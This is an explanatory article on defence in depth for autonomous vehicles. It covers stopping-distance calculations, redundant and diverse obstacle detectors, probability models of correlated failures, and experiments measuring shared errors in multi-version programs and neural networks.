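# Defence in depth with diverse learned components in autonomous vehicles

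## How autonomous vehicles detect obstacles, set their speed and layer their protections

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose computers do some or all of the driving, including steering, choosing a speed and braking, without commands from a person. To do this safely, the computers must detect stationary and moving obstacles in the vehicle's path early enough to stop. Much of this work is done by learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Rule-based components, whose behaviour engineers specify through geometry, logic or equations, do other parts of the work or check the results. Since any one component will sometimes miss an obstacle, designers often combine several that differ in sensor, method or training, hoping that one will detect what another misses.

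### From sensor to brake

An autonomous vehicle can use cameras, radar and LiDAR to detect a pedestrian who steps onto the road 60 metres ahead. A camera captures the scene as a grid of pixels many times a second. A radar sends out radio waves, whose echoes give an object's distance and closing speed but only a coarse outline. A LiDAR times reflected laser pulses to build a cloud of points, each with a measured distance. The points are sparser at longer range. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the settings of a LiDAR in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings, to calculate that an object 75 metres away must be about 17 centimetres wide before a laser pulse is sure to hit it.

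A learned detector turns an image or point cloud into a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" or "car" and a confidence score. Software discards the boxes whose score falls below a threshold. A box in a flat image doesn't include distance, so the system needs another step to find it. A stereo camera estimates distance from parallax, because near objects shift more than far ones between its two images. LiDAR measures distance directly. Bansal and colleagues note that LiDAR's error grows in proportion to distance, while a stereo camera's error grows with the square of distance. A channel is a complete path from sensor to output that performs a function. The stereo camera and its software form one channel, and the LiDAR and its software form another.

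Planning software then compares the pedestrian's position and likely movement with the vehicle's intended path and picks a target speed, which a controller turns into throttle or brake commands. Some vehicles replace most of these steps with an end-to-end model, a single learned model that maps sensor input to a driving path or commands. This can leave fewer intermediate results for another component to check.

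### Stopping distance

Whether the vehicle stops in time depends on a formula from elementary mechanics:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance the vehicle needs to stop, v is its speed when the obstacle comes into view, and a is its deceleration under braking. The delay t runs from that moment until the brakes act, so it includes sensing, detection, computation and brake response. The vehicle travels v·t before braking starts and v²/(2a) while braking. The formula assumes constant deceleration and a stationary obstacle; an obstacle moving towards the vehicle reduces the distance available for stopping.

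Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), brakes at 7.5 m/s² and has a delay of half a second. It covers 10 metres before braking and 26.7 metres while braking, so it stops well short of the pedestrian 60 metres ahead. If the detector misses the pedestrian for another second and a half, the vehicle covers 40 metres before it brakes and needs 66.7 metres in all. It hits the pedestrian at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A vehicle with the prompt detector would need the same 66.7 metres at about 101 km/h. Late detection and excessive speed can therefore cause the same problem, a stopping distance longer than the clear road ahead, and a designer can address it by making the vehicle detect obstacles sooner or drive more slowly.

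Solving the formula for speed gives a highest safe speed of √((at)² + 2aD) − at, where D is the distance at which the vehicle reliably detects an obstacle. With the braking and delay above, the vehicle can travel at up to 64 km/h if it reliably detects obstacles at 30 metres, and 95 km/h if it does so at 60 metres. Doubling the detection distance raises the safe speed by only about half because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

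Road engineers use the same relation. *Sight Distance*, design guidance from the Texas Department of Transportation, allows a human driver 2.5 seconds to react. On level roads, it gives a stopping distance of 197 feet (60 metres) at 30 miles per hour, of which 86 feet is braking. At 60 miles per hour the stopping distance is 566 feet (173 metres), of which 346 feet is braking. A computer can react in much less than 2.5 seconds, but only to an obstacle it has detected.

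### Missed and false detections

A missed detection is a failure to report an obstacle that is there. In the formula, t keeps growing until the detector recovers or the vehicle reaches the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues looked at four fatal crashes under automated control for which public investigation reports existed. In each, the automated system had failed to detect or had disregarded something in the vehicle's path: a truck, a white semi-trailer, a roadside crash cushion, a pedestrian. They caution that this response did not necessarily cause the crash. They also left out many other deaths because there were no public reports, so the four cases establish that such failures kill people but not how often they occur.

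A false detection is a report of an obstacle that is not there. The usual harm is needless braking, which can cause a crash if the driver behind is too close to stop.

Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. A lower confidence threshold lets the detector report more pedestrians who are half hidden or badly lit, but it also reports more shadows and roadside clutter as obstacles. Designers can also require an obstacle to appear in several successive images before the vehicle reacts, which filters out brief false detections but lengthens t. At ten images a second, waiting for five more images adds half a second, during which a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres.

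### Why learned detectors are hard to verify

To verify a component is to show by analysis, not just by testing, that it meets a stated requirement in every case within stated limits. The requirement for a learned detector is hard to state because nobody has a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Engineers therefore train a network on labelled examples, and it learns correlations between images and labels. These correlations carry no logical guarantee for images unlike those in training. Researchers can prove some properties of networks, but Bansal and colleagues point out that proving even simple ones is NP-complete, so every known general method can become impractically slow as the network grows. They also note that the proofs achieved so far cover only small sets of inputs.

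Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) write in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that learned vision may be intrinsically unverifiable against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety, while other learned parts, such as planners, may allow useful proofs. This is narrower than the claim that all neural networks are inherently unverifiable, but it is enough to explain why designers want something alongside the network. Road testing can't easily fill the gap either. Bloomfield and colleagues cite an estimate that vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

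A rule-based detector can be far simpler. One kind works up each vertical column of LiDAR points and treats points as an obstacle rather than ground where the slope between successive points changes by more than a set angle. An engineer can use the sensor's height and beam angles to calculate how tall an object must be for this rule to detect it at a given distance. The calculation holds only if the laser pulses return to the sensor, and fog, dust or a very absorbent surface can prevent that.

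The rule also does not distinguish a child from a litter bin. This hardly matters for emergency braking, since the vehicle must not hit either. But in ordinary driving the vehicle must also anticipate a cyclist's turn and respond to traffic lights, which it cannot do by detecting only that something is there. Designers therefore tend to keep the learned component for driving and consider the rule-based one for checking.

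### Redundancy, diversity and defence in depth

The vocabulary for combining components comes largely from nuclear engineering. Drouin (2016), in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, explains the terms with cooling pumps. Redundancy means having several pumps where one would do. Independence means the pumps have separate pipes and stand in separate compartments. Diversity means some run on electric motors and others on steam.

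Redundancy means having more than one channel for the same function, even if the channels are identical, such as two cameras of the same model. Diversity means making the channels differ in sensor, method, training data or developer so that they fail on different occasions. A camera and a LiDAR that both detect obstacles are redundant and diverse. Diversity is meant to reduce common-cause failures, in which two or more channels fail for the same reason. For example, low sun that dazzles one camera will also dazzle an identical one beside it, and two networks trained on the same images may both lack examples of a person pushing a bicycle. Diverse channels can still share some causes of failure, such as dense fog, which shortens the range of both cameras and LiDAR.

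Defence in depth arranges successive layers of protection so that an accident requires several of them to fail. It began as a military phrase. According to *Defense in Depth*, a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, French and German armies in the First World War used it for deep systems of connected trenches. Staff at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, spoke of "lines of defense". The phrase "defence in depth" seems to have entered nuclear work in 1958, and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission extended it to civilian reactors in a 1965 letter to Congress.

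*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels of protection. Sound design and construction prevent faults, control systems correct abnormal operation, and safety systems handle the accidents that the designers foresaw. Accident management limits severe accidents, and emergency services protect people outside the plant. The rough equivalents on the road would be a cautious choice of speed, ordinary braking, a separate emergency brake, seat belts and ambulances. The advisory group treats independence between levels as a key element, and it warns that a fire, flood or earthquake can both cause an accident and disable the means of coping with it.

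Airbus airliners carry two types of flight-control computer with different hardware and software. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, who worked for Airbus, report in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that an air-conditioning failure on one A320 flight made both computers of one type overheat and fail, because a batch of them contained a part with the wrong temperature range. On an A340 flight, a fault in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. The engineers take the two incidents as full justification for carrying a second type. The incidents show that identical units can fail together in service, even after a development process as strict as any in transport, but two cases are too few to show how often a different unit would have failed as well.

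### Four arrangements

In a parallel arrangement, two or more channels do the same job with equal standing, which engineers call symmetric diversity, and an adjudicator decides what the vehicle acts on when they disagree. Three channels allow a majority vote, but with only two the designer must favour one. The builders of an experimental British-Japanese golf cart, for example, trusted its LiDAR distances over those from its stereo camera and kept the camera as a check. A vehicle that brakes when either channel reports an obstacle will miss fewer obstacles, but brake needlessly more often, than one that brakes only when both agree. Because every channel's output passes through the adjudicator, a fault there can defeat all of them.

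In a driver-with-monitor design, the diversity is asymmetric because one component drives while a monitor checks it and can override it. In a simulation by Bansal and colleagues, the open-source driving software Apollo drove the vehicle while a rule-based LiDAR monitor looked for obstacles that Apollo had missed and braked if one threatened a collision. Because the monitor never has to drive, it can be simple enough to analyse. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the pattern as common in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, but ask whether designers can always find a set of conditions that is safe, leaves the vehicle useful and is easier to assure than the learned component. The monitor's margin must be wide enough for it to act in time, but not so wide that it keeps stopping the vehicle in ordinary traffic.

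**Main system with fallback.** A standby takes over when the main system fails. Traverse and colleagues describe this arrangement on the Airbus A340-600, where one primary computer normally controls the aircraft's pitch. If it fails, a second primary computer takes over, and after that the simpler secondary computers; any one of the four can control the aircraft. The handover only works if the failure is detected, so each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel, and disconnects its own outputs when their results diverge significantly. A learned detector that wrongly reports an empty road with high confidence gives no comparable sign of failure, so a fallback in a car is of little use against missed detections unless something else detects them. A car does have an advantage over an aircraft, because its fallback may only need to bring it to a stop in a safe place.

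An ensemble inside one component trains several networks on the same problem and combines their outputs by vote or average. The networks can differ in training data, structure or training objective. In a variant that Bloomfield and colleagues tried on a radio-controlled model car, one network judged whether the car was on a straight or in a corner, then handed the steering to a specialist network. An ensemble is cheap to add because it needs no new sensor, but its networks share the existing ones, so a dirty lens may mislead them all.

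A vehicle can contain more than one of these arrangements, for example an ensemble inside a driving system that also has a monitor. Each arrangement helps on demands where one part fails and another does not. A demand is one occasion on which a component must respond correctly, such as when a pedestrian is in the path. Two detectors with excellent individual records add little to each other if both miss the same pedestrians in dark clothing. Assessing a vehicle with a camera, a LiDAR and a monitor therefore requires measuring how often they fail together. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, name failure correlation, the degree to which one channel is more likely to fail when another fails, as the key factor in how much diversity helps. They add that studies of conventional software found real gains from diversity, though usually well below what independent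 failures would give.

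## What probability theory says about two channels failing together

If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians, multiplying the two rates suggests that both will miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are statistically independent, meaning that a miss by one detector doesn't change the other's chance of a miss. Early builders of critical software hoped to achieve independence by having separate teams write versions of a program to the same specification without communicating. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that versions need not fail independently even if the teams work in perfect isolation. Their model concerns programs, but it can also describe detectors because its main elements are a population of possible versions and a stream of demands.

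### Why independent development does not give independent failure

Teams could produce many different versions from the specification, some likelier than others. The difficulty θ(x) of a single demand x, such as one pedestrian at a certain distance in a certain light, is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on x. Two teams working independently amount to two independent choices from the possible versions, so their failures on a given demand are independent, and both versions fail on x with probability θ(x)².

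But nobody knows in advance which demand a vehicle will meet next. Averaging over all demands, each weighted by how often it occurs, gives a failure probability of E[θ] for one version and E[θ²] for two together. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what simple multiplication gives. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every demand that can occur is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee consider this unlikely in most applications. They compare it to tossing two similar coins under one of two conditions, chosen at random. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under the first condition and 0.6 under the second. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25. The coins don't affect each other, but a tail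 on one is evidence that the second condition holds, which makes a tail on the other more likely.

The effect can be much larger for pedestrians. Suppose 90% are easy to detect and each detector misses one in 1,000 of them. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because they wear dark clothing at night, and each detector misses 91 in 1,000. Each detector then misses 1% overall. If the same pedestrians are hard for both detectors, the probability that both miss is

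0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091² ≈ 0.00083

That is 8.3 in 10,000, against 1 in 10,000 under independence. The second detector misses 8.3% of the pedestrians the first one misses, instead of its usual 1%, because 91% of them are hard ones. Even so, adding the second detector cuts missed pedestrians by a factor of 12. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) call it somewhat unfair to treat results of this kind as a case against diversity, since diversity can bring considerable benefits without independence.

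A second channel helps less when failures are concentrated on a few very difficult demands. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible demands. Every version handles the most common demand, which makes up 99% of the total, but most versions fail on two of the rare ones. A randomly chosen version fails on 58 demands in 10,000, and a randomly chosen pair fails together on 37, so the second version prevents only about a third of the failures. If the versions failed independently, the pair would fail together on 0.34 demands in 10,000.

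### Detectors built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee draw both versions from the same population, which is a poor description of a camera network paired with a LiDAR rule. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, generalised the model to versions developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB. For a given demand the two versions still fail independently, and averaging over demands gives

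P(both fail) = E[θA·θB] = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. When both methods are the same, it becomes the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. If demands that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and joint failure is rarer than if the channels failed independently.

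To see the size of the effect, keep the same two detectors but let a different 10% of pedestrians be hard for each. Now 80% of pedestrians are easy for both detectors, and the remaining 20% are hard for one and easy for the other:

0.8 × 0.001² + 0.2 × 0.091 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000019

The detectors miss together about 0.19 times in 10,000, roughly a fifth of the independent figure, but a small overlap in their hard cases removes this advantage. If a fraction h of all pedestrians is hard for both detectors, the joint miss rate is 0.0001 + 0.0081 × (h − 0.01). An overlap of 1% of pedestrians, a tenth of each detector's hard cases, brings the rate back to 1 in 10,000. An overlap of 5% raises it to 4.2 in 10,000. A designer who picks a camera and a LiDAR for their different weaknesses therefore still needs to know how often fog, or a parked van that almost hides a person, makes detection hard for both.

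Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. They extended the warning to channels that use different physical measurements. Separate sensors protect well against the physical failure of one, but the designers of the two processing chains may still find the same situations difficult. For example, a camera and a LiDAR on separate power supplies can both feed software whose developers never considered a person lying in the road.

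A weaker result does not need negative covariance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[θA·θB] cannot exceed the geometric mean of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. On average, then, a mixed pair cannot have more joint failures than both of the single-method pairs, though it can have more than the better of them. Littlewood and colleagues describe a manager who pairs a good method with a very different but much less reliable one, and gets more joint failures than two versions from the good method would have had. They also describe the opposite case, in which two mediocre but dissimilar methods beat the two best ones.

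The pedestrian figures show how much accuracy a designer might give up to make the second detector fail differently. If a crude second detector misses 8.3% of pedestrians, whether they are easy or hard for the first detector, pairing it with the 1% detector gives a joint miss rate of 8.3 in 10,000. A second 1% detector that is more likely to miss the same people as the first gives the same joint rate. A simple rule-based detector could therefore reduce joint misses as much as a second network with about one-eighth of its miss rate.

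### Braking on one report or waiting for two

So far a joint failure has meant that both detectors miss, which is the right measure if the vehicle brakes when either one reports an obstacle. The table compares this rule with braking only when both agree and with a two-out-of-three vote. Each detector misses 1% of pedestrians overall and has the same easy and hard miss rates as before. The middle column assumes independent misses, and the last column assumes that no pedestrian is hard for more than one detector.

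| Pedestrians missed per 10,000 | Same hard cases | Independent misses | Separate hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Brake if either of two reports | 8.3 | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| Brake only if both agree | 192 | 199 | 200 |
| Brake if two of three report | 23 | 3.0 | 0.57 |

For false detections, the ranking of the first two braking rules is reversed. If each detector falsely reported an obstacle on 1% of clear stretches of road, with the same division into easy and hard cases, a vehicle that braked on either report would do so needlessly on 192 to 200 stretches in 10,000. Requiring agreement would cut that to between 0.19 and 8.3. These figures depend on the correlation between false detections, which may differ from the correlation between misses. For example, a metal plate on the road might cause a false detection by a radar but not by a camera, even if both are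 poor at detecting people in heavy rain.

Littlewood and Rushby analyse the two errors as failures of omission and failures of commission. The risk from omissions depends on how often real demands arise, because a detector can miss a pedestrian only when there is one. False detections can occur whenever the detector is running. At ten images a second, a detector processes 36,000 images an hour, so one false emergency in a million images means needless braking about every 28 hours. If the vehicle brakes when either of two such detectors reports an emergency, the interval falls to about 14 hours, provided their false detections seldom coincide. This gives designers a strong incentive to make the second detector less sensitive or to restrict when it can act, but either change reduces the protection it provides.

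Littlewood and Rushby discuss an Airbus A340 on which this kind of restriction contributed to an emergency in February 2005. Two engines lost power over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One faulty main computer that still counted as healthy was therefore enough to block this second channel. The investigation did not explain the rule, but Littlewood and Rushby suggest it was meant to avoid false alarms, since a working main computer could judge fuel levels more accurately.

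Majority voting can also make failure more likely on demands that most versions get wrong. If 60% of versions fail on a demand, a vote among three randomly chosen versions fails with probability 0.648, and this probability rises with the number of voters. Eckhardt and Lee show that if a population contains enough such demands, adding versions can eventually increase the overall failure rate. They also consider a more favourable case, in which the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000 and no more than 10% of versions fail on any input. A majority vote among five versions then reduces failures by about two orders of magnitude, compared with more than five if the versions failed independently. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with 5 under independence. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty and chose these distributions for illustration.

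Building the channels by different methods does not reliably solve the problem. Littlewood and colleagues note that one can construct cases in which three equally reliable channels built by different methods do worse under two-out-of-three voting than three built by one method. These calculations assume a perfect adjudicator, but in a vehicle the adjudicator must first determine whether a box in a camera image and a cluster of LiDAR points represent the same object, and it can make mistakes.

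### A main channel and its checker

Popov and Strigini (2010) observe in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* that the most popular defences against design faults are asymmetric, like the driver-with-monitor design. Researchers have mostly studied symmetric designs, which have been more controversial. Popov and Strigini argue that asymmetric designs have the same difficulties and some subtler ones.

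A checker's coverage is the proportion of the main channel's failures that it catches. If the main channel fails with probability p and the coverage is c, both fail with probability p × (1 − c). Since a good main channel rarely fails naturally, engineers often estimate coverage by fault injection, which means causing errors deliberately and counting how many the checker catches. Popov and Strigini discuss the limits of this method, one of which appears in the pedestrian example with shared hard cases. If an engineer deletes pedestrians at random from the main detector's output, the checker will catch 99% of them, because most are easy to detect. But it catches only 91.7% of the pedestrians that the main detector really misses. The engineer would therefore predict 1 joint miss in 10,000, when the true figure is 8.3. The estimate is right only if the injected errors resemble real ones in difficulty,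 and an engineer who knew the real ones that well could probably fix many of them.

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance when the checker is simple enough to be "possibly perfect". Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, while the other is hard-wired and so much simpler that an assessor might reasonably believe it has no design faults.

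Let pA be the probability that the main channel fails on a random demand, and let pB be the probability that the checker is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system can fail only if the main channel fails and the checker is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect checker fails every time the main channel does. Whether the checker is perfect is a fact about the whole component and does not vary with the demand. The main channel's failure on a hard demand is therefore no evidence about it, and the two probabilities can be multiplied:

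P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians and a checker has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 1 in 10,000. Two independent detectors that each miss 1% would give the same figure, but here it averages over two possibilities. Under the pessimistic assumption, there is a 99% chance that the vehicle never misses a pedestrian for whom the checker is responsible, and a 1% chance that it misses 1 in 100. Every vehicle with the same flawed checker would share the flaw, so a manufacturer cannot expect the risk to average out across its fleet.

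The bound has several conditions. Either channel must be able to bring the system to a safe state without the other, with very little shared machinery between them. The checker must have shown no failure in its final testing, since one failure disproves perfection. The assessor's doubts about the two channels must also be independent, and they may not be. An assessor who sees the main channel fail might suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would cast doubt on the checker too. Littlewood and Rushby collect such doubts in a separate probability C, the chance of a fault common to both channels, and the bound becomes

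C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessor's estimates for the two channels, excluding common faults. With C at 1 in 100,000, PA at 1 in 1,000 and PB at 1 in 100, the result is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection, and they describe their value for PB as deliberately conservative. For a monitor that reads the same sensor as the main channel, they add a similar term for failures of the shared parts. A better proof of the monitor's software does nothing to reduce that term.

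A monitor can also work as specified and still do harm. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor on an Airbus A300 classified roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign of a data bus fault. The aircraft had stalled and was in fact rolling that fast. An automatic reset then blanked the main cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the match between a monitored property and the event it stands for varies from one demand to another, so engineers must assess the reliability of that match and cannot call it perfect. The same holds for a LiDAR monitor in a car. However well engineers have verified its rule, whether a pedestrian in fog reflects enough laser pulses depends on the difficulty of the demand, so the covariance term applies again.

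### Which assumptions hold for trained networks

Some of the theory fits networks better than it fits programs. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating θ(x) would require many independently developed versions, which a software project almost never has. A developer of networks can repeat the same training fifty times from different random starting weights and count how many of the networks miss a given pedestrian. The theory assumes that versions are chosen at random from a population, which is an idealisation for programming teams but describes this process almost literally.

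Independent development is harder to defend when two networks learn from the same recordings. To include this in the model, let θS(x) be the difficulty of x for networks trained on a particular dataset S, and let θ(x) be its average over the datasets that the developer might have collected. If two networks differ only in their random starting points and share a dataset, the probability that both fail gains a third term:

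P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ) + E[VarS(θS)]

The new term, which cannot be negative, is the variance in difficulty from one dataset to another, averaged over demands. If some possible datasets include people pushing bicycles and others do not, the term reflects the risk that both networks are trained on the same dataset without them. Collecting separate data for each network removes this term but leaves Var(θ), because a pedestrian who is almost invisible in the image is difficult whatever the training data.

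Developers can also lose diversity while improving each network. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, examine how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. A comparable risk arises for networks when a company collects difficult scenes from its vehicles and retrains both detectors on all of them. Each detector should then miss fewer pedestrians, and both should miss the same pedestrian less often. But the remaining misses may be concentrated on scenes that nobody collected, in which case the joint miss rate would fall by less than the individual rates suggest.

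Another weak point is Eckhardt and Lee's assumption that the mix of demands stays the same over time, since a vehicle may move to a darker or rainier city. If the share of hard pedestrians in the example rises from 10% to 30% and neither network changes, each detector's miss rate still rises from 1% to 2.8%, and the joint miss rate with shared hard cases triples to about 25 in 10,000.

A learned checker that is known to miss some pedestrians has a probability of imperfection of 1, so it does not lower the product bound of Littlewood and Rushby, which is then the main channel's own failure rate. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, confine the original bound to special cases where one channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect, and go on to study a channel that is only "quasi-perfect". Two networks that both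 make known errors still need the model of Littlewood and Miller, which requires someone to measure the covariance.

That measurement concerns two particular networks, whereas the formulas above average over all the networks a developer might have trained. A particular pair can be much better or worse than average. For two known versions, Littlewood and colleagues replace each difficulty in the formula with 1 where the version fails and 0 where it succeeds. The joint failure rate is again the product of the individual rates plus a covariance. Engineers can estimate this joint rate by running both networks on the same labelled scenes and counting the pedestrians that both miss.

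The difficulty is the number of scenes required. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that, for a single system, 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000 demands without a failure. For a pair of detectors, that means about 46,000 pedestrians, representative of those the vehicle will meet on the road, with none missed by both detectors. They add that the conservative course after any fix is to treat the program as new and count only the failure-free operation since. By that rule, a company that retrains its detectors every month would have to restart the count each time.

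## Experiments on how often different programs and networks make the same errors

Researchers began counting shared failures in the 1980s by studying N-version programming, in which a majority vote picks the output from several separately written versions of an ordinary program. These experiments matter for vehicles partly because the programs failed rarely, as a vehicle's detectors should. Most later experiments on networks have involved much higher error rates.

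### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with one another. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Once a program had passed 200 random acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more random inputs and compared its output with that of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

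The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

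Some of the shared mistakes came from the geometry of the task. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The second mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

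The published counts also show that the benefit of a second program depends heavily on which two programs a designer pairs. Program 8 failed on 323 of the million inputs. Program 20 failed on only 936, but these included all 323 of program 8's failures, so using it as a second channel for program 8 would have prevented none of them. Program 22 was the least reliable, with 9,656 failures, but it shared only 36 of them with program 8. It gave the right answer on the other 287 inputs that program 8 got wrong, so it would have been the better partner if the system could tell which answer to trust.

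Voting among three programs still reduced failures substantially. Knight and Leveson's later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, gives an average failure rate of 7 in 10,000 for one program and 0.4 in 10,000 for three programs voting together, an improvement of about 17 times. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600 times.

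Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, analysed faults in 36,123 programs written to one specification for a programming competition, using the theories of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude from this study and from Knight and Leveson's data that adding a second program reduces the probability of failure by one or two orders of magnitude on average. Competition entries include many wrong answers that no manufacturer would release, so the figure is only a rough guide even for conventional software.

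### The dispute over the 1986 experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected Knight and Leveson's experiment as a casual classroom exercise. They argued that the task was too small to allow much diversity, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own experiment with six programs in six languages, in which only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

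Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, as had happened repeatedly among their 27 programs. They found no evidence in the published papers that the UCLA group had tested for independence. They also pointed out that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the teams less room to differ.

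A larger experiment led by NASA supports Knight and Leveson's main point. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan, Kelly and colleagues, 1991) compared the estimated failure probabilities of single programs and groups of programs. According to Knight and Leveson, the NASA experiment used 20 programs and 921,000 inputs and also found that the programs did not fail independently. The average failure rate fell from 60 in 10,000 for single programs to 2 in 10,000 for groups of three, a factor of 30.

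Knight and Leveson claimed only that their programs did not fail independently, and they accepted that N-version programming might work well without independence. Their critics may be right that better development reduces shared failures, since neither side had run the controlled comparison that would settle the question. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, later described the correlation of faults as still a matter of debate.

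Cost limited this kind of research because each new version needed another team. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that cheap code from large language models has led people to try producing many versions again.

### Test mileage and the appeal of redundancy

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, first consider how much testing a single perception system would need. In 2019, 3,046 people died on German roads, or about one for every 250 million kilometres driven. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicle causes fatal accidents at a rate below p per kilometre, a manufacturer must drive it at least about 3/p kilometres without one. This is because, if the true rate were p, the chance of driving N kilometres without a fatal accident would be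 (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when N is about 3/p.

In their most favourable case, the three mathematicians require the vehicle to be ten times safer than a human driver and allow perception errors to cause half of the remaining deaths. The distance is then 250 million × 3 × 10 × 2, or 15 billion kilometres. One labelled image for every 10 metres makes 1.5 trillion images. At five minutes per image and the German minimum wage, labelling them would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's gross domestic product that year. Their least favourable case needs 23,000 trillion images.

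They call several of these factors ad hoc, but the calculation gives 75 billion images even without the tenfold safety margin and the allowance for other causes.

Redundancy seems to make the target failure rate easier to verify. If two channels fail independently and the vehicle brakes when either reports an obstacle, each channel's failure rate need only be below the square root of the target for the pair. Engineers can verify this higher rate with far fewer images. In the favourable case, the number needed falls from 1.5 trillion to about 52 million for two channels, and to 1.5 million for three.

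How much of this saving survives depends on the correlation coefficient of the errors, ρ. It is 0 if the errors of two channels are independent and 1 if the two channels always err together. When each channel fails with probability p, the earlier covariance formula becomes

P(both fail) = p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

Dividing by p gives the probability that the second channel fails when the first has failed, p + ρ(1 − p). This is close to ρ when failures are rare. The second channel therefore cannot reduce failures by more than a factor of 1/ρ, however good the two channels are individually. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that a ρ of only 0.01 increases the favourable case for two channels from 52 million images to 37 billion.

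### Correlated errors in image networks

To measure ρ in practice, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters from the EMNIST dataset, and animals and machines in the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The two networks in a pair had the same training images or separate ones, the same structure or one extra layer in the second network, and the same or different schemes for choosing random starting weights. The researchers tried each of the eight combinations ten times.

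When the networks were trained on the same images, ρ was 0.71 for the letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for the photographs. Changing their structure or starting weights made almost no difference. Training them on separate images lowered ρ to 0.57 or 0.58 for letters and 0.65 or 0.66 for photographs. Statistical tests rejected independence for every combination.

The networks trained on separate images had less correlated errors but were also less accurate, so their joint errors did not fall. The published averages imply that both networks misread the same letter about 6.5% of the time, whether or not they shared training images. On the photographs, joint errors rose from about 22% with shared images to about 26% with separate ones, so a designer who looked only at ρ would have chosen the worse pair.

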